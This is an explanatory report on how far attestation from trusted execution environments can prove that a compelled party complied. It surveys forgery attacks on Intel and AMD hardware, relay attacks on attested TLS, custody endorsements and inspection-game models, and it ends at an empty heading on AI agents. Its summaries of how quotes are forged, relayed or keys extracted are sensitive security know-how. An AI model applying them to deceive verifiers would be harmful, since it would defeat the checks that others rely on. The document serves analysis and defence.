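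AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop *Mior* (2026), an attack that redirects the security processor's writes to a graphics card the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team explains that the security processor seems to read the values back to check them, and the card can return the expected values. Part of the real table stays unprotected. The debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and in a separate test a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports described a harmless one.

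Three related attacks appeared between October 2025 and June 2026:

- *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table with a single eight-byte write during start-up and forged attestation values. AMD released fixes, according to The Hacker News (2025).
- *BreakFAST* tricked the security processor into changing the chip's internal settings, and also forged attestation.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the security processor work from out-of-date copies of memory. This allowed them to alter the record that holds the measurement, and it required control of the hypervisor but not the firmware.

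*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains why the attacks on AMD's internal network keep recurring. The security processor relies on its reads and writes reaching the right place, but untrusted software can change where they go. The routing settings involve dozens of components, too many to test exhaustively, and one wrong route can undo protections the security processor has just set up.

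Intel's TDX also has to cope with untrusted firmware, but Schlüter and colleagues could not look for an equivalent flaw there because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite an earlier Google review that considered malicious firmware and found no weakness, though its reviewers also complained about missing documentation. The shortage of published attacks is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's design is better. In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (November 2026), Kovacs reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that two chipmakers had disclosed.

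### Skyfall and the microcode signature flaw

Skyfall, made public in November 2026 alongside Mior, reads protected data on AMD processors but does not forge reports. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the virtual machine's saved state into the cache. The processor doesn't clear this data as it normally would, so the hypervisor can recover it through a timing side channel known since 2025.

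In *SKYFALL*, researchers recovered a virtual machine's saved register values, the data the processor was working on when the machine paused. These included a disk-encryption key, but the researchers had modified the test machine to pause at the right moment. They expect a real attacker could reach that moment by stepping through the program. The paper also describes recovering decrypted microcode and memory reserved for managing the system.

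Skyfall could defeat a proof that depends on the demanded program keeping a key secret, including a proof that the only key to a dataset no longer exists. It would not affect a quote that contains only the program's output.

The flaw in AMD's microcode signature check affected the processor's own instructions. A processor accepts a microcode update only if the manufacturer has signed a hash of it. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's check used an insecure hash function. An attacker could therefore construct a different update with the same hash, and the original signature would be valid for it.

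Anyone with administrator access could therefore change what the processor's instructions do. In Google's demonstration, the instruction that supplies random numbers returned 4 every time. If a protected program used this instruction to create its private key, the target might be able to guess the key. The program would be unaltered and its launch measurement correct, so reading the source code would not reveal the problem. AMD has since corrected the check, and attestation reports can show that a machine has the update.

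### The attacks compared

The costs cover special equipment only, not the server or the attacker's time.

| Attack | Product | Access needed | Cost | Result | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (August 2018) | Intel SGX | Software on the machine | None | Attestation key extracted | Patched |
| Microcode signature flaw (February 2025) | AMD processors, including those with SEV-SNP | Administrator | None | Processor instructions altered | Patched |
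| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical, plus control of software | Under $1,000 | Attestation key extracted | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of software | Under $1,000 | Quotes forged on Intel; programs' keys extracted on AMD | Out of scope for both; microcode can't fix Intel's current chips |
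| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware and hypervisor | None | Measurement forged, memory read and changed | Patched |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Brief physical access, plus control of software | $159 | Measurement forged on TDX | TDX's stronger mode does not prevent the forgery |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware, hypervisor and a device such as a graphics card | The card | Measurement forged, memory read and changed | Security firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
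| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None | Protected data read | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

These attacks cost little, but not everyone could carry them out. The teams were specialists, and some spent months working out how undocumented parts of the chips behave. But the teams have published much of their work, including the designs and code for DDRop, so a later attacker has far less to work out. Whether a target would attempt such an attack depends on how much it stands to lose by complying.

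### The defence that cloud operators control access

The chip makers' position has a sensible basis, because they designed these server products for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company mainly needs protection from other customers, intruders and dishonest administrators. Locked rooms and supervised staff make it hard for any of them to install an interposer.

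The defence is incomplete even there. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a rogue technician or contractor might have access to the servers. Someone could also install an interposer while the equipment is in transit, and a government could compel an operator to allow access. They argue that brief physical access is therefore a realistic threat, since vendors advertise confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself.

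The defence fails completely when the target runs its own hardware. In Chuang and colleagues' summary, chip makers advise users to make sure they trust their cloud. In compellence, the target is the cloud operator, so the advice would require the demander to trust the party it has threatened. A demander with that much trust in the target would not need attestation, because it could take the target's word.

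Attestation from the target's own machine still has some value. It can reveal honest mistakes, such as running the wrong version of a program, and it makes tampering harder for an outsider who has broken into the target's systems. It also rules out lies by a target with neither the skill nor the time to attack its own hardware. A small company with a two-hour deadline probably couldn't mount any of these attacks from scratch, though one that expected a demand could extract a key in advance and use it whenever one arrived.

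A target that rents its machine is much less able to cheat, because it can't open the server and normally doesn't control the hypervisor. Schlüter and colleagues did not test Fabricked on rented servers, partly because cloud providers restrict firmware changes even when a customer rents a whole machine. To rely on this protection, the demander needs evidence that the quote came from a machine in the cloud company's custody, and a reason to think that the company is not helping the target. A government target may be able to order a cloud company in its own territory to cooperate.

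### Which flaws can be patched

The manufacturer can fix a flaw in firmware or microcode on machines it has already sold. Fabricked, Mior, Skyfall and the microcode signature flaw belong to this group. Schlüter and colleagues proposed that AMD's security processor should either check that the routing is locked before it writes the table, or lock the routing itself. The security processor must also rebuild its own map of memory after the lock, because malicious firmware could set up the diversion beforehand. Together, these two steps stop the attack. Schlüter and colleagues also found that the chip does not route the security processor's writes as its documentation suggests, and could not tell whether correcting this would require new hardware.

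WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop exploit the way the hardware encrypts memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't use microcode to change how its current processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will last as long as the chips do, often many years.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Its encryption was not deterministic, and it detected when someone replaced new data with old. But it could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel dropped these protections on servers to cover up to a terabyte. They think combining strong protection with that much memory needs further research, so a new generation of chips will not necessarily solve the problem.

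When a patch exists, the demander still has to check the version numbers in the quote and reject old ones. Otherwise the target can leave its machine on old firmware and forge a measurement there. Intel and AMD also tie their keys to the firmware version, so a key extracted from outdated firmware can't sign as a newer version. Neither safeguard helps against TEE.fail, which extracts the key from a fully updated machine and can be repeated by the owner after each update.

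Patches also arrive late. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. For about eight months, anyone else who had found the flaw could have forged reports from a fully updated machine. A demander who accepted an AMD report in January 2026 now has less reason to believe it, even if it was genuine.

None of these results shows a forged measurement on an AMD server that uses DDR5 memory and has every fix installed. Going by these results, such a server is a better source of evidence than one with Intel TDX, which DDRop can defeat even when every update is installed. But between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five software-only attacks on SEV-SNP's attestation or the records behind it. A demander should therefore expect more flaws, and expect that a capable target might know of one before AMD does.

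## Which machine answered, and who vouches for it?

A target that can't forge a quote may be able to borrow one. Suppose the demander orders the target to delete a stolen customer file from a certain server and asks for a quote from an approved deletion tool. The target leaves that server alone, rents another one and runs the tool there on a copy of the file. It then answers the demander's challenge in four messages:

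1. The demander sends the target a nonce.
2. The target sends the same nonce to the rented server.
3. The rented server signs a quote containing the nonce and returns it to the target.
4. The target sends the quote to the demander.

This is a relay attack. The quote passes every check because a genuine processor loaded the right tool and signed after the demander chose the nonce. The nonce shows when the processor signed but doesn't identify the machine.

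If the demand is to run a program, any genuine machine will do, so a relay does no harm unless the demander sends the program confidential data, which the target may be able to read on the way. A relay defeats a demand for deletion, because the demander needs evidence about one particular machine.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

An obvious precaution is to tie the quote to the demander's own encrypted connection. *Attested TLS* does this by combining attestation with TLS. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test whether the tie holds.

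A TLS connection creates its keys in stages. The two sides first exchange public values and compute a shared secret. They use this secret to derive handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the opening exchange, including the server's certificate. They derive the application keys, which encrypt the actual data, only after the server has finished its part of the handshake. In the designs the team tested, the server produces its quote during the handshake, before the application keys exist, so the quote can't contain anything derived from them.

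Designers have tried putting other values in the quote's data field. The team tested seven options:

| Value in the quote's data field | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, as of July 2026 |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | – |
| The "early exporter", computed from the client's first message | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | – |
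| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. If the data field holds only the client's nonce, the attacker can use the four messages above. If it holds the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the protected machine. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can at best be tied to the handshake keys, not to the keys that protect the data.

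The attack requires a private key, which makes it harder for an outsider. The public record of the flaw, the CVE Program's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), lists physical access, side channels and related processor attacks as ways to extract the key. A target that owns the server already has physical access, and TEE.fail showed that an owner can extract keys from memory cheaply.

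The record, CVE-2026-33697, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. When the record appeared in March 2026, there was no patch, and the US cybersecurity agency had recorded no exploitation. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding and names the other affected systems. Sardar writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive outside security review of one of them, Meta's Private Processing, had not found the relay attacks.

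The score is higher than Fabricked's 5.9. TEE.fail has no score because chip makers consider it out of scope, but a target that can use TEE.fail doesn't need a relay.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the Consortium archived its proof of concept in July and that the company Privasys dropped attestation during the handshake in September. They considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable at that point. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its code for AMD processors could accept a report with an empty data field. Such a report isn't tied to any connection.

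### Attestation after the handshake

The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake, when each side can compute an *exporter*, a value derived from that session's secrets. The attested program puts the exporter in its quote, and the demander compares it with their own. A target that relays a quote from a rented server has one session with the demander and another with the server. The two sessions have different exporters, so the relayed quote doesn't match and fails. This works only if the measured program computes the exporter itself and won't sign a value that the target supplies. The proposal is still undergoing formal analysis.

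*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different fix. The software attests that the server's contribution to the current session's key came from inside the protected machine, and holds back the client's data until that check succeeds. It needs no changes to existing applications. On servers with processors from the Chinese company Hygon, small requests took 57 to 66 percent less time than with an existing method that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

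Gu and colleagues also describe two ways to mount a relay, either of which is sufficient. In the first, the attacker has the service's credentials and access to a live machine that the client's policy accepts. In the second, the attacker has the credentials and a copy of the secret that the quote attests to, and can then use any computer. A target has its own credentials and can usually rent an acceptable machine, so preventing the first kind of relay depends heavily on how narrowly the demander defines "acceptable".

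Even a quote perfectly tied to the connection doesn't identify the machine. The target can forward the whole encrypted connection to the rented server without reading it. The demander would then be talking to the program that signed the quote, but on the wrong server. *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks that the part of a machine that received a challenge and the part that produced the evidence are on the same chip. It encrypts the nonce with a key that only that chip can derive, so evidence from elsewhere fails. The demander still has to know which chip the evidence should come from.

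A demander can know that the machine that answered is the one that held the data only if someone recorded that machine's identity earlier. A company that lends a dataset to a contractor could note the identity in the first quote, before handing over the data, and require the same identity when it demands deletion. A demander whose file was stolen has no such record, and no quote can show that a given server once held the file.

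### Is the hardware at fault?

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the fault lies in how some protocols tie evidence to a connection, and that the processors still isolate programs and sign genuine evidence. The article was a reply to press reports suggesting that the findings had broken confidential computing's core trust mechanism. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, and the article recommends a method that Anjuna already uses. But its central point agrees with the research, which assumes that the hardware is sound.

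In Van Lare's method, the verifier attests each enclave before any connection exists and gives a shared secret only to those that pass. The enclaves then use the secret to set up their connection. An impostor that cannot attest never receives the secret, so it can't join the connection.

That works well against an outsider but has two weaknesses against a target. First, the rented server in the opening example *can* attest, so it would receive the secret unless the verifier also checked its identity. Second, the method assumes that a secret given to an enclave stays there, but an owner willing to open the server can extract it. Van Lare's defence of the hardware is therefore accurate for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts, but it gives little assurance to a demander whose target owns the machine.

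### Statements about who holds the machine

If a machine's owner can attack its hardware, the demander needs to know who owns it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a quote certifies what code is running but not where it is running. For example, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with an Intel server can run it in a basement and obtain a TDX quote that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

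A *custody endorsement* fills this gap. It is a signed statement by a data-centre operator or similar party that it physically holds a given machine. Engineers have proposed three main versions:

| Proposal | What gets signed | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) | The operator signs a statement that a machine with a certain identity belongs to a named owner | Draft format published; first version of Intel's tool only extracts identities |
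| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | A TPM in the data centre signs the server's start-up state, and the operator certifies the TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud | Human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine | Witness checks are in use; the automated levels are not |

POE is the simplest approach. An Intel server generates a platform identity when it first starts and includes it in its quotes. The operator signs a statement linking the identity to an owner, usually named by a web domain such as csp.example. The demander checks that the identity in the quote matches the one in the statement.

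A key stolen with TEE.fail from the target's own server doesn't get around this check, because the key's certificate carries that server's identity, which no cloud company has endorsed. But the target could extract a key from an endorsed server if it got physical access to one. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) adds that the party signing an endorsement need not be the owner it names. A demander should check both the signer and the named owner, or a target could present an endorsement signed by its own subsidiary.

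DCEA gives more evidence but is harder to set up. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a blog post on the same subject, describes four steps for a server whose host software nobody trusts:

1. The server starts under a dynamic root of trust, and its TPM records the software that runs the virtual machines.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records show approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its own quote.
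4. The demander sends fresh nonces, receives one quote from the processor and another from the TPM, and checks that the two fit together.

A target that ran the virtual machine at home but used a TPM in a data centre would have to make the two quotes agree. Limits on response time also make it easier to notice requests being relayed over a long distance. Unlike POE, DCEA provides evidence about the hypervisor, which matters because attacks can come through the host software. DCEA requires the cloud company to give customers access to the TPM and support the special start-up, and many don't.

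"Proof of Cloud" is Flashbots' term for the general idea and also the name of an alliance that keeps a registry of checked machines. The registry had no public search interface when the Ritual engineer reviewed it. The alliance's witnesses can vouch for a server even if its operator won't sign anything. Checking processors one by one doesn't scale to a large cloud, but it could suit a dispute about one server.

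All three describe a machine at one moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine out of its data centre, and the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired. Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years.

### Google Cloud, Azure and AWS compared

The three largest cloud companies already sign different things:

| Service | Signed evidence of custody | Main difficulty for the demander |
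|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machines | None in the TDX or SEV-SNP quote | A quote from elsewhere can look the same |
| Google Cloud, Confidential Space | Google signs a token | Runs only packaged applications, called containers |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft certifies the key of a virtual TPM | The processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's software, not the target's |
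| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS signs the attestation itself | AWS is the only source for every part of the evidence |

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* lists only Intel components as the roots of trust for a TDX quote. But Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs it provides, which name the customer's virtual machine and project. DCEA's prototype links such a TPM to the quote. According to the Ritual engineer, Google was also working on its own way to link quotes to its machines, possibly for mid-2026. In June 2026, DigiCert (2026), a company that issues certificates, announced a third-party service that attests workloads on Google Cloud. DigiCert developed it with Google over a year, so the service is more independent of the target than of Google.

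On Azure, a layer of Microsoft software runs beneath the customer's operating system inside the protected region. Evidence about the customer's own software comes only from the virtual TPM, which that layer manages. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't confirm that the running version matches it. A demander gets good evidence that the machine is in Azure but has to rely on Microsoft for much of the rest.

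Nitro is the easiest to check because one signature covers both the software and its location. If the target rents from AWS and has no influence over the company, that signature may be all the demander needs.

### What the demander gains from a custodian

A custody endorsement moves the demander's trust from the target to the custodian. This helps if the two are independent, because a target that rents its server can't open the machine. To attach an interposer, the target would need help from someone at the cloud company, who would risk exposure for one customer.

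The gain disappears if the target is the cloud company, owns it or can give it orders. The custodian can also cheat in ways an ordinary customer can't, because it controls the hypervisor and firmware, which attacks such as Mior require. On Google Cloud, Google also supplies hardware-description tables containing code that the customer's kernel runs, and it publishes no signed reference values for them. The BadAML attack showed that code in malicious tables can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server, but the Ritual engineer reports no cloud company using it.

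Practitioners already require more than a quote. After TEE.fail became public, Flashbots explained that BuilderNet's operators must use approved clouds and that the network checks their IP addresses as well as their attestations. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail already had such controls or added them.

When the demand is to delete a stolen file, even an honest custodian can't confirm from the quote that the tool ran on the server with that file. If the demander knows the target's cloud account, the custodian's records of that account may be more useful than the quote.

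### Chip makers, suppliers and states

The manufacturer is also a party to be trusted. Whoever can use a chip maker's root key can certify a signing key that was never in a chip, and so produce valid quotes without breaking any hardware. The evidence for the various ways it could go wrong differs a great deal:

| Possible failure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A manufacturing fault weakens the keys | Documented: some AMD Zen 5 processors could supply insufficiently random numbers while reporting success |
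| A cloud operator changes what a protected program does | Researchers have demonstrated methods |
| A state secretly orders a cloud company to hand over records | Documented: the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, by the Ritual engineer's count |
| A chip maker certifies a false key | Follows from how certificates work; the Ritual engineer gives no example |
| Chip makers keep a copy of every chip's secret keys | Conjecture |
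| A state orders a chip maker to hand over keys or sign false certificates | Conjecture |

Sardar and colleagues cite the AMD fault because others may be able to guess a program's keys if it builds them from poor random numbers. The fault does not show that anyone broke an attested connection.

A national security letter is a demand for records that usually forbids the recipient to mention it. The Ritual engineer argues that such a letter could make Intel or AMD hand over the keys of individual processors, but calls this speculative. The letters cover only certain kinds of business records, so forcing a company to surrender a signing key or sign something false would probably require a different legal order. Complying would also endanger the company's whole business if a single employee disclosed it. The engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, making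 a similar argument about cloud companies.

The demander needs to know whether the *target* could arrange any of this. A small company has no power over Intel. A government might, if Intel or one of its suppliers operates on its territory, so a quote is weaker evidence when the target is that government or has its protection. If that government is the demander, its power over Intel or the supplier is no reason for it to doubt the quote, but may give the target a reason to refuse to run the hardware.

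### Revocation and evidence from before a leak

When a chip maker learns of a stolen key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and relying parties then reject new quotes signed with that key. If a firmware flaw led to the theft, the maker also releases a fix and certifies new keys for machines that install it.

Revoking a key doesn't undo decisions the demander has already made. Suppose a target extracts its server's key on 1 March and presents a quote on 1 April. The quote passes every check, so the demander drops its threat. When Intel learns of the extraction on 1 June, the demander knows only that it happened at some earlier date. Any quote signed with that key is then doubtful unless the demander can show that it was signed before the extraction.

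Keeping the quote doesn't prove to a third party that it is genuine. A thief with the key can sign a new quote containing an old nonce, and someone who first sees it in July can't tell it from one made in February. An independent timestamp from February would rule out such a forgery, provided the key was stolen later.

The period of doubt can be long. Sardar and colleagues reported the relay flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025. They informed the IETF in January 2026 and presented their results publicly, but the vendor did not make its own announcement until 27 February, almost five months after the report.

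Asking for fresh evidence after the repair helps with some demands. The target can rerun a program on an updated machine and show that a monitor is blocking its network scans today. But repeating a deletion isn't useful, because if the April quote was false, the target had two more months to copy the file, and a genuine erasure in June would not reveal whether it had.

The draft by Bronk and colleagues includes no way to cancel a single custody endorsement. The issuer can revoke its own signing certificate, but that cancels every endorsement under it, so the draft suggests separate certificates for separate fleets or batches. When a server changes owner, the operator should reset it, which creates a new platform identity that no old endorsement matches. If the operator forgets, the buyer gets a machine that may still appear to be in the data centre.

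### Rivals who trust no common chip maker

Two hostile states may have no manufacturer that both trust. European governments already depend on foreign chip makers, as Sardar (2026) notes in slides on digital sovereignty. Germany's information security office told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty". Sardar and colleagues cite this to support their findings, but the part they quote concerns dependence on outside services and doesn't mention relays.

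Using several roots of trust reduces reliance on any one of them. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes how Apple does this for some of its AI services, which run on Google servers with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. For any component that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors. It also keeps its own permanent ledger of the hardware, so it doesn't have to rely on Google to identify which machines belong to the system.

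Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American, so the same government might compel more than one of them, and their roots of trust may not be independent. If two independent roots each have a 5 percent chance of being compromised, there is a 0.25 percent chance that both are. If there were a 3 percent chance that one government would compel both vendors, the chance of both roots being compromised would be at least 3 percent, however well each vendor guarded its keys. Jonathan Sandhu, an enterprise systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what would happen if Google received a government request that Apple would have fought.

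Rivals could instead run the same program on two machines, one with an American processor and one with a Chinese processor such as Hygon's, and compare the signed outputs. A false result would pass only if both machines gave the same wrong answer. Each state would need to trust only the root it preferred. The Ritual engineer points out that adding operators strengthens this kind of check but weakens secrecy, because every machine that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. The method therefore suits a public program on data that both sides may see.

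It doesn't suit deletion, because the stolen file is on the target's machine and an accurate answer from a second machine isn't evidence about the first. For deletion, both roots of trust would have to attest to the same server. The demander would want a processor from a maker it trusts, in a building the target doesn't control, while the target would worry that the foreign chip might reveal its other secrets.

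Hardware that both sides could inspect would avoid some of these problems. The Trustless TEE Initiative supports work on open chip designs, ways to examine a finished chip without destroying it, and signing keys derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The signing project alone is planned to take four years, so rivals in a dispute today would have to choose among existing manufacturers.

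## How should the demander weigh an attestation that the target could forge?

If a quote passes every check, either the target complied or it forged the quote to escape the threat. The demander can estimate how likely each is, but the target chooses between them, and its choice depends on how good the demander's checks are.

### What an accepted quote is worth

Let f be the chance that the demander rejects an honest quote, and q the chance that it rejects a forged one. The demander may reject a quote because of anything it checks, such as a bad signature or a data centre's reply that it has never held the server. If the demander starts out believing with probability p that the target complied, Bayes' rule gives its belief after accepting a quote:

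P(complied | accepted) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If the prior probability of compliance is p = 0.5, then out of 200 targets, 100 complied and 100 forged their quotes. The demander rejects 5% of honest quotes (f = 0.05), so it accepts 95 of them. If it rejects 95% of forged quotes (q = 0.95), it accepts 5 of those, so 95 of the 100 accepted quotes are honest and its belief in compliance rises to 0.95. If it rejects only 20% of forged quotes (q = 0.2), it accepts 80 of them, so 95 of the 175 accepted quotes are honest and its belief rises only to about 0.54.

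A low q also makes rejections less informative. When q is 0.95, 5% of rejected quotes are honest, but when q is 0.2, 20% are. If the demander punished every rejection in the second case, one in five of its punishments would fall on a target that had complied.

If the demander checks only the quote, q, the chance of rejecting a forgery, may be very low. A forgery signed with a stolen key, like those of Chuang and colleagues, fails only when an honest quote would also fail, for instance during an outage. So q equals f, the chance of rejecting an honest quote, and an accepted quote leaves the demander's belief at 0.5. To raise q, the demander needs evidence that a forger can't produce with a stolen key, such as a custody endorsement or the endorsement by organisations that *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes as a defence against physical attacks.

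The calculation also treats every target that didn't comply as a forger. Suppose only 10 of those 100 targets can forge a quote and the rest refuse. With q at 0.2, the demander accepts 8 forged quotes along with the 95 honest ones, and its belief that a target complied rises to 0.92. Estimating the target's skill can therefore matter as much as choosing the hardware.

### Comply, forge or refuse

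The starting belief of 0.5 was an assumption, but a target can work out its chances of being caught before deciding what to do. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that a statistical test becomes a game once the inspected party can manipulate the data.

Suppose that complying costs the target C, forging a quote costs c, and the demander threatens a loss of T. The demander carries out the threat if the target refuses, or if it rejects the target's quote for any reason. The target's expected costs are:

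- Comply: C + fT
- Forge: c + qT
- Refuse: T

Complying is cheaper than forging if C + fT < c + qT, which rearranges to

q − f > (C − c)/T

Complying is cheaper than refusing if C + fT < T, which gives

f < 1 − C/T

Suppose C is $1 million, T is $5 million, and c is $159, the price of parts for the interposer that De Meulemeester and colleagues built. Then q − f must exceed 999,841/5,000,000, or just under 0.2, and f must be below 0.8. If f is 0.05, the demander has to catch roughly one forgery in four.

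| q | Comply | Forge | Refuse | Cheapest | Belief after acceptance, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1,250,000 | $1,000,159 | $5,000,000 | Forge | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | $1,250,000 | $1,500,159 | $5,000,000 | Comply | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | $1,250,000 | $4,750,159 | $5,000,000 | Comply | 0.95 |

The two calculations disagree at low values of q. When q is 0.3, Bayes' rule leaves the demander barely more confident than before, yet a target with these costs would comply, because forging would cost it about $250,000 more than complying. When q is 0.2, the target would forge, so even a belief of 0.54 that it complied is too high. A demander that knows the target's costs should use them to set its starting belief.

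The $159 covers the parts for one interposer when buying enough for ten. It leaves out research and assembly, the server itself, and the time of someone skilled enough to control the host software and use the interposer. Even if these brought the cost of forging to $100,000, the threshold for q − f would fall only to 0.18. The cost of forgery protects the demander much better when it is close to the cost of complying.

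In this example, a forger who gets caught loses almost no more than a target that refuses outright, so the target has little reason not to try forging. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains, and he considered responses that go beyond restoring the earlier situation. If the demander adds a $5 million penalty for any rejected quote and q is 0.2, forging costs about $2 million and complying costs $1.5 million, so the target complies. But the penalty also falls on honest targets whose quotes fail, doubling their expected loss from $250,000 to $500,000.

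### How far the example can be trusted

The example illustrates a single demand and assumes that both sides know all the costs and probabilities. It also assumes that the demander is certain to carry out the threat after a refusal or rejection and to drop it otherwise.

If the demander's behaviour is less predictable, the evidence has to be better. Let x be the chance that the demander carries out the threat after rejecting a quote, and h the chance that it does so even after accepting one. The condition for complying to be cheaper than forging becomes

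(q − f)(x − h) > (C − c)/T

If x is 0.8 and h is 0.1, q − f must exceed about 0.29 instead of 0.2. If x equals h, the left side is zero, and even perfect evidence can't make the target better off complying than forging. Good evidence therefore can't replace the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs.

The demander may also misjudge C. If deleting a dataset would really cost the target $3 million in lost business, q − f must exceed 0.6. A target that plans to forge has a reason to understate this cost so the demander will accept a weak check.

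Repeated demands raise the chance of falsely rejecting an honest target at least once, but they can also raise the chance of catching a forger. If the false rejection rate f is 0.05, a target that honestly meets ten demands has a 40 percent chance of at least one false rejection. If each check catches a forgery with probability q = 0.2 and the checks are independent, a target that forges ten times has an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once. Repeating a check that the target can already pass with a stolen key does not improve the chance of catching it.

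### Lessons from inspection games

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the early 1960s, when governments wanted to know how inspectors could verify arms-control agreements. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items from a collection that the other side may have tampered with to hide a violation.

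*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models a choice similar to the one between complying and forging. Its simplest version assumes no false alarms. If the penalty for a detected violation is four times the gain from an undetected one, the inspected state complies as long as the chance of missing a violation is below 80 percent. The example above has the same threshold when f is zero, because a successful forgery saves the target about $1 million and a failed one leaves it about $4 million worse off than complying.

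When checks can produce false alarms, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. If the target always complied, checks could produce only false alarms, so the demander would do better not to check. A target that expected no checks would then stop complying.

In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector credibly announces in advance how strict its test will be, and then always applies that test. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. A demander could similarly publish the measurements and firmware versions it will accept, and what will happen if a quote fails.

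Making the announcement credible is harder in compellence. If the checks are good enough to make the target comply, every rejected quote comes from a target that did comply. A demander that understands this gains nothing by carrying out the threat at that point and may relent, but a target that expects it to relent will forge. The demander must either be prepared to punish a target it believes is honest or have another way to resolve rejections.

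Stricter rules don't always help, because they can raise f as well as q. Suppose q is 0.2 and f is 0.05, a gap of 0.15. If requiring a custody endorsement raises q to 0.6 and f to 0.1, the gap widens to 0.5 and the target complies. If a one-hour deadline instead raises q to 0.25 and f to 0.15, the gap narrows to 0.1 and the target has more reason to forge.

Some checks are too expensive to repeat often. A demander might be able to send an inspector to the target's server room only once in three days, while the target can see when the visit happens. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of this problem. If an inspection is certain to catch a violation under way, and being caught costs the target as much as an undetected violation would gain it, the best schedule is as follows:

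1. On the first day, visit with probability 1/4.
2. If the visit is still unused on the second day, make it with probability 1/3.
3. If it is still unused on the third day, make it then.

This schedule gives a 25 percent chance of a visit on each of the first two days and a 50 percent chance on the third. If the inspector commits to it, using a device that picks the days at random with verifiable odds, the inspected party complies while a visit remains but is free to violate after the last one. A target told to stop scanning a network could therefore wait for the inspector to leave and start again.

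Other researchers have applied game theory to attestation. *PowerAlert* (2017) describes an integrity checker that measures a machine's power use. Its game includes the probability that the attacker evades a check, for example by restoring the original contents of memory before the check begins. In *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021), the defender is checking its own devices rather than an opponent's. It first decides how often to attest each device and by which method, and an attacker then chooses which devices to attack.

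### Commitments between AI agents

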